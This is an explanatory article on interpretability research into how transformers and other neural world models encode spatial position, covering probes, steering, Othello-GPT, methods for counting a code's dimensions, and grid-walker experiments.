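# How neural world models represent spatial position: the dimensions and angles of learned position codes

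## What a position code is and how researchers look for one

A position code is the part of a neural network's internal state that varies with location in space. Networks can learn one without being given a map. A network trained only to predict the next move in lists of moves often develops internal values that reveal the current position of the player or walker. Researchers have found such codes in models of board games, mazes and city streets. This research belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that examines how trained networks work inside. Much of it concerns the geometry of the codes, meaning how many directions a code takes up in the network's internal space and the angles between those directions.

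### Hidden states and world models

A sequence model takes a list of tokens (words, moves, pieces of an image) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Most current sequence models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to each vector. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is the hidden state. A hidden state with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space, so "direction", "angle" and "distance" have their ordinary geometric meanings.

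The term "world model" has two uses. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from reward, it often means a separate module that engineers build to predict what actions will do. In interpretability, it means a learned internal representation of an environment's state and rules that supports prediction or planning, and researchers have to look for it inside the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, gave a precise definition for the state part and left the effects of actions to future work. On their definition, a hidden state contains a world model if some simple function, usually a linear one, maps it onto a simplified description of the environment, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a complicated enough one could compute the description itself rather than read it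 from the hidden state.

They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute the same description directly from the input, and as emergent only if no simple function can compute it from the output. It is causal if the description determines some aspect of what the network does. Accuracy alone doesn't show that any of these conditions is met, because a lookup table can predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly without containing a model of the game.

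### Place in the world and place in the input

Transformers also need a positional encoding, which marks a token's place in the input, such as second or fortieth. It is easily confused with a position code, which represents where something is in the world. Suppose a walker on a grid steps east, east, north, west. Its location is the sum of its steps, one cell east and one cell north of the start. A second walker who steps east and then north reaches the same cell two tokens earlier. On reaching that cell, the two walkers should have the same position code but different positional encodings.

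*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on grid walks and examined the hidden state just after the first attention step. The hidden state contained two spatial coordinates (the displacement divided by the number of steps so far) and a time code that depended only on the number of steps. The axes were nearly at right angles to each other.

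The separation is not always complete. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) compared two maze solvers with different positional encodings. One had a single direction in its hidden state for each passage between neighbouring cells. The other, which had learned its positional encoding during training, used two directions for each passage, one specific to that passage and one associated with the semicolons that separate passages in the input. Spies and colleagues suspect that the second network had not fully separated positional information from its world model, which would explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks along one direction had failed.

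### Four tools on a sixteen-cell grid

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer transformer, on random walks over a 4×4 grid. Each cell has an arbitrary two-letter name, and a typical input begins "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". Because the names change from walk to walk, the network cannot memorise that "ab" is a corner and has to infer the layout from the moves.

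To fit a **linear probe**, the researcher records many hidden states *h* along with the true coordinates (*x*, *y*) of the cell, then finds the matrix *W* and offset *b* that bring *Wh + b* as close as possible to those coordinates. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. On this grid, R² rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. Each row of *W* is a readout direction, the weight vector for one coordinate. It may differ from the encoding direction, which is the direction the hidden state moves when that coordinate changes and everything else stays fixed.

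A good probe score shows only that the hidden state contains information about position. Simple features of the input may already provide much of that information, so *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every score with a floor, the score those features reach by themselves. A high score also does not mean that position makes up much of the hidden state. To test that, the grid-walker researchers reversed the regression, predicting the hidden state from two spatial features and one for time. The R² was 0.86 to 0.99, so the three features accounted for most of the variance in the hidden states of those small networks.

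**The difference-in-means direction.** For each cell *c*, the researcher averages all hidden states recorded while the walker stands on *c* and subtracts the average over all cells:

*u*(*c*) = mean of *h* at *c* − overall mean of *h*

The grid yields sixteen such vectors. The method involves no fitting and assumes no coordinates, so it works equally well for places with no natural numerical order. But it relies on other influences averaging out. If walks tended to reach the corners late, the vector for a corner would partly reflect time in the walk as well as position.

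**Principal component analysis (PCA)** ignores the labels. It finds the direction along which a cloud of hidden states varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Baumgartner and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each cell and plotted the first two components. By layer 7, these lined up with the *x* and *y* axes, and the plot looked like a map of the grid. In the last two layers, the plot instead showed clusters of cells that allow the same moves. Because PCA ranks directions only by variance, a weak position code could appear in the tenth component while the first two track something unrelated.

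**Interventions.** The first three tools only describe hidden states. An intervention changes one, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the output with what the researcher predicted. It comes in three common forms:

- *Ablation* removes something. Baumgartner and colleagues set the hidden states of all earlier direction words to zero at a chosen layer, then asked the network to complete a loop back to its starting cell. On loops of four to twelve steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 on. By that depth the network no longer needed the record of moves, which fits the layer where the probe score peaked.
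- *Patching* copies part of one run into another. The same researchers took the output of layer 1's attention at a direction word and transplanted it into a walk with a different direction word. In 97.4% of trials the network's prediction followed the transplanted direction.
- *Steering* adds a chosen vector. To shift the walker from cell *a* to cell *b*, one replaces *h* with *h* − β*u*(*a*) + α*u*(*b*), where α and β set the strength. If *b* lies on the eastern edge, EAST should then drop out of the predicted moves. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, call this edit teleportation, and it worked for most intersections in a model of Manhattan taxi rides.

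### The Othello-GPT episode

Researchers developed much of this method on one small network. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses, sometimes far from the square just played. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of squares. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games could not explain this, because a version trained without the quarter of possible games that begin with one particular opening move still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

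They then tried to read the board from the hidden state, with each square labelled black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% error of the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, reduced the error to 1.7%. To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden state by gradient descent until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed. They then counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed, judged by the altered board. The average fell from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. The board code evidently affected the output, and it appeared to be nonlinear. But a nonlinear probe is itself a small network, so it might have been computing the board from simpler features.

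In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network and changed only the labels, marking each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on these labels, up from about 75% on black and white.

Algebra shows how relabelling could make such a difference. Let *s* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *p* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when *sp* = +1. A linear probe can add *s* and *p* but cannot multiply them. Over a whole game, a black disc falls at one end of the mine–yours direction on black's turns and at the other end on white's, so the probe can get almost no information about colour from that direction alone. It can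 still separate empty squares from occupied ones, which probably explains much of its 75%. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which most likely explains the earlier success.

The new directions also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for a square to the hidden state at each layer, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as gradient descent had brought them. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left an error of 0.02. They also found attention heads that attended only to one player's moves, which is evidence for the mine–yours variable that does not depend on any probe. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) made the same change of labels and found that a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer version of the network. Late in a game, however, Othello-GPT often determines the legal moves at an earlier layer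 than the one where the complete board becomes readable, so the board code is not the whole mechanism.

Whether a code looks linear depends on the variable one tries to read. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. Its code is linear for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation, but nonlinear for distance. Similarly, if *x* and *y* are linearly readable, so are the diagonal coordinates *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, but the distance to a goal and the compass bearing towards it are not linear in *x* and *y*. A poor linear score for either would rule out only a linear code for that variable under that labelling, and would not show that the network lacks a map. The same issue arises for Sudoku in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), where the natural unit of the code might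 be the single cell or the larger groups of cells that the rules constrain.

Linear probes for Othello give 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares, but a list of these directions doesn't show how they are related. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that combines a vector for each square with a vector for each state (mine, yours or empty) by multiplication. With 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the states, it matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters. The directions for different squares therefore share structure.

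### Why dimensions and angles matter

Researchers can describe any position code by the number of dimensions it occupies and the angles between its directions. On the 4×4 grid, the sixteen difference-in-means vectors sum to zero if the walks visit all cells equally often, so they span at most fifteen dimensions. If the network stores location as two straight coordinate axes, all sixteen lie in a plane. A researcher could decode the cell perfectly from either arrangement. Baumgartner and colleagues found a cosine of about −0.04 between their readout directions for *x* and *y*, an angle of roughly 92 degrees.

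The angle between two encoding directions determines how much one variable affects the measurement of the other. Suppose a hidden state contains an amount *a* of unit direction *u* and an amount *b* of unit direction *v*, with an angle θ between them. Projecting the hidden state onto *u* gives *a* + *b* cos θ, which equals *a* at 90 degrees but includes half of *b* at 60 degrees. A fitted probe can compensate by tilting its readout direction away from *v*, which is one reason why readout and encoding directions differ. The angle also matters for steering, because adding *k* along *u* shifts the projection onto *v* by *k* cos θ. Correcting a network's estimate of the agent's position without disturbing its estimate of the goal's position therefore requires knowing that angle.

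The number of dimensions in a position code affects how much of the code an edit removes. Erasing two directions of a fifteen-dimensional code, for example, leaves thirteen for later layers to read. The number of dimensions also limits how far apart the directions can be, because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. If a network gives each of several thousand places its own direction in a hidden state with fewer dimensions than that, some of the directions must overlap. Beckmann and colleagues traced illegal turns in their Manhattan model to interference from this kind of overlap.

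## What it means to count the dimensions of a position code

A sixteen-cell grid can take up two dimensions of a hidden state or fifteen, and the figure a researcher reports depends partly on the network and partly on the method of counting. Researchers use the word "dimension" for at least five quantities:

- the number of variables a probe reads, such as two for *x* and *y*
- the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent variables needed to locate a point on the code, however the code bends
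- the linear dimension, which is the number of directions needed to hold a stated share of the code's variance
- the participation ratio, a soft count of directions computed from the same variances
- the number of dimensions a researcher has to edit to change the network's behaviour in a stated way

A probe that reads two variables, *x* and *y*, has two rows whatever network the researcher fits it to, so the number of rows does not measure how many dimensions the network uses to represent position.

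### Counting directions by their variance

The linear dimension and the participation ratio both start from the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest. The 90% linear dimension is the smallest number of eigenvalues, taken from the top, that add up to at least 90% of the total. The participation ratio is

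PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Suppose a code has eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 10. The top two account for 80% of the variance and the top three for 90%, so the 90% dimension is 3 and the 95% dimension is 4. The participation ratio is 10² / (16 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 100/34, or about 2.94.

If *D* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly *D*, so *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) treats it as the number of equally active dimensions. Weak directions hardly affect it. A fifth eigenvalue of 0.01 would raise the rank in the example from 4 to 5, but the participation ratio only from 2.941 to 2.947. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives the example of a connection between two brain areas that has ten dimensions formally but effectively about two.

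World-model researchers often use another soft count, the effective rank. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) divides each eigenvalue by the total to get a share *p*, and defines the effective rank as exp(−Σ *p* log *p*). For eigenvalues of 4, 4, 1 and 1, it is 3.30. Both formulas are reasonable, but a result from one can't be compared directly with a result from the other.

Two networks can have equally good position probes but very different dimension counts. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports on retrained versions of LeWorldModel, a planning model that encodes each image of a small two-room arena as 192 numbers. Under a single test protocol, linear probes for the agent's position had an R² of about 0.997, with scores within 0.0006 of one another across training runs. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives an effective rank of 18.6 for one run and 67.8 for another.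 In the run with the higher rank, straight-line distance over all 192 numbers no longer put places in the right order, although two linear readouts still recovered the position. The cause is uncertain because several training settings differed between the runs and each run used a single random seed.

### Intrinsic dimension

Suppose a network stores a compass heading θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). One number locates any point on this circle, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. No straight line contains the circle, so its linear dimension is 2, and because the variance is equal in both directions, the participation ratio is also 2. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, found a code with two such circles in a small network trained to add numbers modulo 53. The network placed each number on both circles, so two angles are enough to locate it, and four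 dimensions held 99.5% of the variance.

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) describes intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of coordinates needed to specify a data point with almost no loss of information. The usual estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each hidden state to its two nearest neighbours, and divides the larger by the smaller. If the hidden states lie on a *d*-dimensional surface and are spread evenly over short distances, the share with a ratio below μ is 1 − μ^(−*d*). The median ratio is then 2^(1/*d*), which is 2 on a line, about 1.41 on a sheet and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

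Large-scale bends don't affect TwoNN because it uses only close neighbours, but noise does, because it scatters those neighbours in every direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, added noise to synthetic data of known dimension and found that TwoNN's estimate was far too high. TwoNN also fails on very regular data. If a network stores the 4×4 grid as a flat map, every cell has at least two equally close neighbours, so every distance ratio is 1 and the estimate is infinite. TwoNN is therefore suitable for thousands of irregularly spaced states, but not for sixteen cell averages.

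Intrinsic dimension can be much smaller than linear dimension. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) ran sets of 10,000 template sentences through language models of different widths. TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension on the order of 10 at every width, while the 99% linear dimension was on the order of 1,000 and grew in proportion to width. A position code could also curve through many more linear dimensions than its intrinsic dimension, though this study tested only sentences.

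### The dimensions an edit has to change

A single edit adds one vector to the hidden state, so every successful steering experiment involves, in a sense, one dimension. A useful count has to cover a specified set of changes. One natural choice is the smallest number *k* such that replacing *k* dimensions can move the network from any place to any other. For a flat map of the grid, *k* is 2. For a code with a separate direction for each cell, it can be as high as 15, but the network may not use them all. If the network lists only the legal moves, its output depends on four yes-or-no facts about the cell (whether the walker can go north, south, east or west), so editing four directions could be enough.

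In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how language models represent whether an answer is correct. They distinguish three easily confused kinds of experiment. Steering along a direction tests whether it has an effect, and erasing a subspace tests whether the signal depends on it, but neither gives the number of dimensions involved. To find that number, they used distributed alignment search, which learns *k* directions, swaps the part of the hidden state along those directions between a correct and an incorrect answer, and checks whether the prediction flips. They found at most five causal dimensions. Probes restricted to a chosen number of dimensions did best with between two and eight.

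The count also depends on what the edit is for. The teleportation edit on the Manhattan model uses only two place directions. To remove the model's record of its past positions, Beckmann and colleagues replaced, at every earlier move, the whole subspace that held 90% of the variance of the place directions. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, decoding accuracy for the current intersection then fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. The same edit in a random subspace of equal size left accuracy at 99.8%.

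### A perfect probe on a fifteen-dimensional code

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the hidden states of Llama-2 language models at the last token of a place name. They also described how such a probe could mislead. If the model had a separate, nearly orthogonal direction for each country, a probe could sum those directions, weighted by each country's latitude, and read latitude quite well. The model would then represent only which country a place is in, and the geography would come from the labels used to fit the probe.

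The 4×4 grid gives an exact version of this problem. Let each cell *c* have its own unit vector *e*(*c*), at right angles to the other fifteen. After subtracting the mean, the sixteen vectors span fifteen dimensions, with equal variance in each. Every pair of cells is equally far apart, so nothing in the code marks two cells as neighbours. Now take the weight vector

*w* = Σ *x*(*c*) *e*(*c*), summed over all sixteen cells

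Projecting the hidden state for cell *c* onto *w* gives exactly *x*(*c*), and projecting it onto a second weight vector gives exactly *y*(*c*). When coordinates are measured from the centre of the grid, the two weight vectors are at right angles, as they would be for a flat map. The table compares this code with one that stores *x* and *y* along two equal, perpendicular axes.

| Measurement | Two straight axes | One direction per cell |
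|---|---|---|
| R² of a probe fitted on all sixteen cells | 1 | 1 |
| R² on cells held out one at a time | 1 | −0.14 |
| 90% linear dimension | 2 | 14 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 15 |
| Share of the hidden state's variance that *x* and *y* explain | 100% | 13% |

We can see why the held-out scores differ if we number the rows and columns 0 to 3 and fit the probe on every cell except the corner at (0, 0). With one direction per cell, the corner's direction never appears during fitting and gets a weight of zero, so the probe returns only its offset, (1.6, 1.6), the average position of the other fifteen cells. Repeating this for every cell gives an R² of −0.14, slightly worse than guessing the centre of the grid each time. With two straight axes, any three cells that don't lie on one line determine the probe, and it reads the other thirteen correctly.

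A perfect two-variable probe therefore does not show that the code is two-dimensional. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing the probe on places excluded from its training, because a probe tested on new walks through familiar cells would succeed with either code.

Passing the test rules out a pure list of places, but it doesn't establish that the code has two dimensions. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a probe on 80% of Manhattan's intersections and tested it on the rest. It predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, even though the model's place directions spread over hundreds of dimensions. Those directions evidently carry enough information about location for the probe to interpolate. Held-out scores also need a baseline. In a randomly initialised network of the same design, the same test gave 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, most likely because rides through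 neighbouring intersections tend to share origins and destinations.

### How to hold out places

Most places held out at random still have close neighbours in the fitting set. Gurnee and Tegmark used a harder test, leaving out whole countries, US states or New York boroughs. For each target place, they measured error as the share of places whose predictions fell closer to the target's true location than its own prediction did, so chance is 0.5. For the largest Llama-2 model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left out the country, and from 0.262 to 0.433 when they left out the borough. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. They called this weak evidence for a learned map, because a hierarchy of membership features that cut across national borders could give a similar result.

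A probe can also locate held-out places from spelling patterns that their names share with the training places. Garg predicted the same coordinates from short runs of letters in each place name, without a language model. On held-out world places, this method reached an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the largest Llama-2 model. For New York, it reached 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the probe, so little of the probe's accuracy there needs a map of the city to explain it.

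*CartoVec* (2026), which builds numerical descriptions of locations from open map data, uses a systematic version of the block test. It divides the region into tiles, assigns all the census areas in a tile to the same group, and tests on each group in turn. Larger tiles make the test harder because the probe has to extrapolate further, so papers should report the tile size with the score.

### Predicting the hidden state from the coordinates

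The reverse fit runs a probe backwards and predicts the hidden state from the coordinates:

*h* ≈ *m* + *x* *a* + *y* *b*

Here *m* is a constant vector, and *a* and *b* are the encoding directions for *x* and *y* in a linear fit. The R² of this fit is the share of the hidden state's variance that the coordinates explain. If each cell has its own direction, *x* and *y* explain only two of fifteen dimensions of equal variance, or 13%, even though the forward probe is perfect.

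A high reverse score, like those of the grid-walker transformers, limits the linear dimension. If two coordinates explain 90% of the variance, that variance lies in a plane, and the 90% dimension is at most 2. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* also trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The spatial and time features were also readable from these networks' hidden states, but explained only part of them.

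A low reverse score is harder to interpret because the position code may bend or give each place its own direction, or the hidden state may contain a lot besides position. If a flat two-axis code has a variance of 2 and unrelated content has a variance of 8, the reverse fit scores only 20%, although the position code is exactly two-dimensional. Averaging the hidden states for each place before fitting can distinguish these cases, provided the unrelated content averages out. The score then rises to 100% for the flat code but stays at 13% for the code with one direction per cell.

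The same calculation can also erase a variable. *LEACE* (2023) makes a variable unreadable to linear probes by reducing its covariance with the hidden state to zero. When the researcher knows the variable's value for every state, the smallest such edit subtracts the reverse fit's prediction and restores the mean. On the grid with one direction per cell, erasing *x* and *y* this way leaves 87% of the variance. The sixteen cells remain distinct, so a nonlinear probe could still identify the cell and recover its coordinates. *MANCE* (2026) describes a similar problem for yes-or-no concepts. Linear erasure removes one direction, but a nonlinear probe can still detect the concept from differences in how the two groups vary.

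### Why two counts may not be comparable

The number of dimensions depends on which of a network's internal vectors the researcher measures. *GOLeWM* (2026) trained a world model that describes an image both with a set of "slots" for separate objects and with a single pooled vector. For the same images, the effective rank was about 10 for the slots joined together and about 82 for the pooled vector, although the pooled vector had fewer entries. The training objective pushed the pooled vector, but not the slots, to vary equally in all directions.

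Measured dimension also varies with layer depth. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) used TwoNN to measure intrinsic dimension in language models and found that it rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle-to-deep layers and declined towards the output. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio rose and fell similarly in Llama 3.

Small samples make the participation ratio too low. Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule which, when the researcher records every entry of the hidden state, reduces to

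1/measured ≈ 1/true + 1/number of states

A code with a true participation ratio of 100 would appear to have a ratio of about 50 when measured from 100 states and about 91 from 1,000. A corrected estimator stays nearly constant as the sample grows. The measured dimension also depends on which places the sample covers. Walks confined to half of the sixteen-cell grid visit eight cells, and if the code has one direction per cell, the averages for those cells span at most seven dimensions. Even a random walk over the whole grid visits the central cells twice as often as the corners, and weighting cells by visits lowers the participation ratio from 15 to 14.3.

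Preprocessing can change a count more than any of this. In the example with eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, suppose the researcher forgets to subtract the mean, and the mean is a vector of length 10 at right angles to the four directions. The mean then adds an apparent eigenvalue of 100, and the participation ratio falls from 2.94 to 1.21. If the four directions are individual entries of the hidden state and the researcher rescales each to unit variance, the eigenvalues become 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the participation ratio rises to 4. Beckmann and colleagues instead rescaled every place direction to the same length, so that strongly and weakly marked intersections counted equally.

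The dimension count depends on the formula and threshold, even for identical data. The place directions in the Manhattan model have a 90% linear dimension of 244 and a participation ratio of 101. This gap is unsurprising because, according to earlier work that Chun and colleagues cite, keeping as many top components as the participation ratio gives typically captures only 70–80% of the variance.

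Counting the dimensions of raw hidden states includes everything the network stores, not just position. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) separates the factors by varying one while holding the rest of the context fixed, then subtracting the mean for that context. The dimensions of two factors sum to the dimension of their combined subspace if their separate subspaces share no direction. If position and the goal each take two dimensions but together take three, their subspaces share one dimension.

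For two counts to be comparable, both reports have to state:

- the layer, the token and the width of the hidden state
- whether the count uses raw states or one average per place
- which places the data cover, how many states there are, and how the researcher weighted them
- any centring, rescaling or correction for sample size
- the formula and, for a linear dimension, the variance threshold
- for a count based on edits, which dimensions the researcher changed and what change in output counted as success

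The probe score should be reported separately from the dimension count. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, report the participation ratio of a planning model's states on held-out data separately from the R² for reading the agent's position. The model's width can also change how a count looks. Beckmann and colleagues' wide taxi model had a 90% dimension of 244, and their narrower one had 210. The wide model has 1,600 dimensions in all and the narrow one 384, so the place directions take up 15% of the available dimensions in the wide model and 55% in the narrow one.

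## Codes that work like a pair of coordinates

The most compact position code for a flat world has one straight axis per coordinate, so a step east shifts the hidden state by the same vector wherever the walker stands. Two studies of transformers trained on grid walks come close to finding such a code. In the grid-walker study, researchers derived the code from the workings of a single attention layer. In the GPT-2 models of Baumgartner and colleagues, a map-like code builds up over eight layers, mostly through steps that are still unknown.

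### Walks with a fixed endpoint

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* used random walks with a constraint. A walker starts at the origin of an unbounded grid, takes a set number of steps right, left, up or down, and must finish at a given endpoint. All routes that meet the constraint are equally likely. The network reads the moves so far and predicts the next one. The researchers used three versions of the task:

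- Walker L has to return to its starting cell.
- Walker D ends at (4, 0) or (−4, 0), and the input doesn't reveal which.
- Walker O has to avoid certain cells on the way to its endpoint.

For Walker L, the correct prediction has a simple formula. Let *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*. Every move changes *u* by +1 or −1 and *v* by +1 or −1, so the walk splits into two independent one-dimensional walks. With τ steps remaining, the probability of a move that changes *u* by Δ*u* and *v* by Δ*v* is

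P = ¼ (1 − Δ*u* · *u*/τ)(1 − Δ*v* · *v*/τ)

Suppose an eight-step walk begins right, right, up. The walker is now at (2, 1), so *u* = 3 and *v* = 1, and has five more steps to get home. For the next step, the formula gives 48% for left, 32% for down, 12% for up and 8% for right.

The order of the moves doesn't matter. Up, right, right leads to the same cell as right, right, up, with the same five steps left, so the probabilities are the same. After four steps of an eight-step walk, the 256 possible sequences end in only 25 cells. For all three walkers, the current cell and the number of steps taken form a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps all the information the past gives about the future.

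### Three features after the first attention step

The researchers trained 36 small transformers with one or two layers and hidden states of 32 to 256 dimensions. Every network came within 0.015% of the lowest possible loss. The reverse fit predicts the hidden state after the first attention step from *x*/*t*, *y*/*t* and log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps taken. The researchers fitted it to hidden states averaged over all walks that reach the same cell at the same time, and its R² was 0.86 to 0.99.

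Averaging removes any differences between routes to the same cell, so the score describes how the network arranges places and times rather than everything in a single hidden state. A hidden state also contains, for example, a vector for the latest move, because attention adds to the residual stream without erasing its contents.

The fit had similar scores on combinations of cell and time that the researchers had left out when fitting. It was much worse after the feed-forward network that follows attention. Each row of the table covers twelve networks.

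| Walker | Held-out R² after attention | Held-out R² after the feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| L (returns to start) | 0.93–0.99 | 0.71–0.86 |
| D (two possible endpoints) | 0.96–0.99 | 0.64–0.81 |
| O (obstacles) | 0.84–0.97 | 0.08–0.75 |

### How an average becomes a coordinate

An attention head gives each token so far a weight, then adds the weighted sum of one vector per token to the current hidden state. In these networks the weights are almost equal, so after *t* moves each move has a weight of about 1/*t*. The vector for a move is very nearly the sum of a constant, a part that depends only on the move's direction, and a part that depends only on when the move came. In the network the researchers analysed most closely, interactions between direction and time made up less than 0.002% of the variance.

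Write *a*(right) for the direction part of a move to the right, and so on. After training, opposite moves have opposite vectors: *a*(left) ≈ −*a*(right) and *a*(down) ≈ −*a*(up). For the prefix right, right, up, the direction parts average to

(*a*(right) + *a*(right) + *a*(up)) / 3 = ⅔ *a*(right) + ⅓ *a*(up)

After three steps the walker is at (2, 1), so *x*/*t* = ⅔ and *y*/*t* = ⅓, which are the two coefficients. If the next moves are left and down, their vectors cancel two of the earlier ones. After five steps the walker is one cell east of the start, and the average is ⅕ *a*(right).

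The time parts average to a vector that depends only on *t*. This vector mostly follows log *t*, although a second direction accounts for about 6% of its variance. Without this time code, the network would confuse some places. For example, the walks "right, up" and "right, up, right, up" both average to ½ *a*(right) + ½ *a*(up), but the first ends at (1, 1) and the second at (2, 2).

The two spatial axes hold the average displacement per step, so a later layer must combine them with the time code to recover the location, multiplying *x*/*t* by the number of steps *t* to get *x*. A linear probe on these three features can't do this exactly when walks of different lengths are mixed together. Edits would also have to account for time, since moving the walker one cell east means adding *a*(right)/3 after three steps but *a*(right)/7 after seven.

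The spatial part is two-dimensional because opposite moves have opposite vectors. If the four moves instead had perpendicular vectors of equal length, a probe could still read *x*/*t* perfectly by giving right a weight of +1 and left −1. But the average would also depend on how many of the moves were horizontal, so a step right and back would give a different average from a step up and back. For unconstrained random walks of a given length, *x*/*t* and *y*/*t* would then explain only two-thirds of the variance that comes from the moves.

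This also shows that the code could have had only a few dimensions. At a given *t*, an equal-weight average of four vectors can vary in at most three dimensions, whatever the vectors are, and training reduced that number to two.

*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) described a very similar mechanism for counting. It showed that self-attention can implement counters indirectly, which is enough to recognise certain languages of nested symbols. A counter that goes up for one symbol and down for another tracks position along a line, and the grid walkers run two such counters at once.

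### From shared coordinates to different predictions

The average displacement is not yet a prediction. Walker L's formula needs *u*/τ, the diagonal coordinate divided by the number of steps remaining. If the whole walk has *T* steps, then

*u*/τ = (*u*/*t*) · *t*/(*T* − *t*)

The first factor comes from the spatial axes and the second from the time code. Multiplication is nonlinear, so the feed-forward network probably multiplies them, which would explain why the linear fit worsens there.

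The researchers built artificial grids of points in the three-feature space and tracked them through the later stages to see what happened to the coordinates. The grids bent into a different shape for each walker. By the output they were nearly flat again, with at least 91% of the variance in two dimensions.

The averaging step doesn't depend on where the walk has to end, so networks trained on different walkers should have similar states after attention and different ones afterwards. The researchers tested this with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If *A* and *B* hold two networks' averaged states for the same list of cells and times, with the overall mean subtracted, then

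CKA = ‖*A*ᵀ*B*‖² / (‖*A*ᵀ*A*‖ ‖*B*ᵀ*B*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. After attention, networks trained on different walkers scored 0.95 to 0.97, as high as networks trained on the same walker. One-layer networks for Walker O were the exception, but even they stayed above 0.72. After the feed-forward step, the similarity between those networks and the ones for Walker L fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

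### More than the next step requires

Walker O tests whether the network keeps only the information it needs to predict the next step. Because of the obstacles, the cells (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0) have identical next-step probabilities, so such a network could merge them. But the three cells remain distinct after attention, and the geometric features still account for most of the hidden state. Similarly, in Walker L all four moves from the starting cell are equally likely however many steps remain, yet the time code still separates early visits from late ones.

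The researchers favour an architectural explanation for the surplus, in which averaging produces the coordinates with so little computation that the network would gain little by discarding them. Another possible explanation is predictive sufficiency over the whole future: the three cells lead to different walks later on, so a complete summary of the past has to separate them. But a transformer has access to the full list of moves at every step, so it loses nothing if it merges cells at one token and separates them at the next.

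A small experiment on networks other than the grid walkers also counts against the idea that networks keep only the information they need to predict the next token. The LessWrong post *Two failed pre-registered predictions* reports a prediction, made before training, that a maze solver would not retain its starting cell, because the next step depends only on the current cell and the goal. The prediction failed, as the trained network's probe score was 0.15 above an untrained network's, exceeding the preset threshold of 0.10. The networks were tiny, and the post suggests that attention may simply copy early tokens forward.

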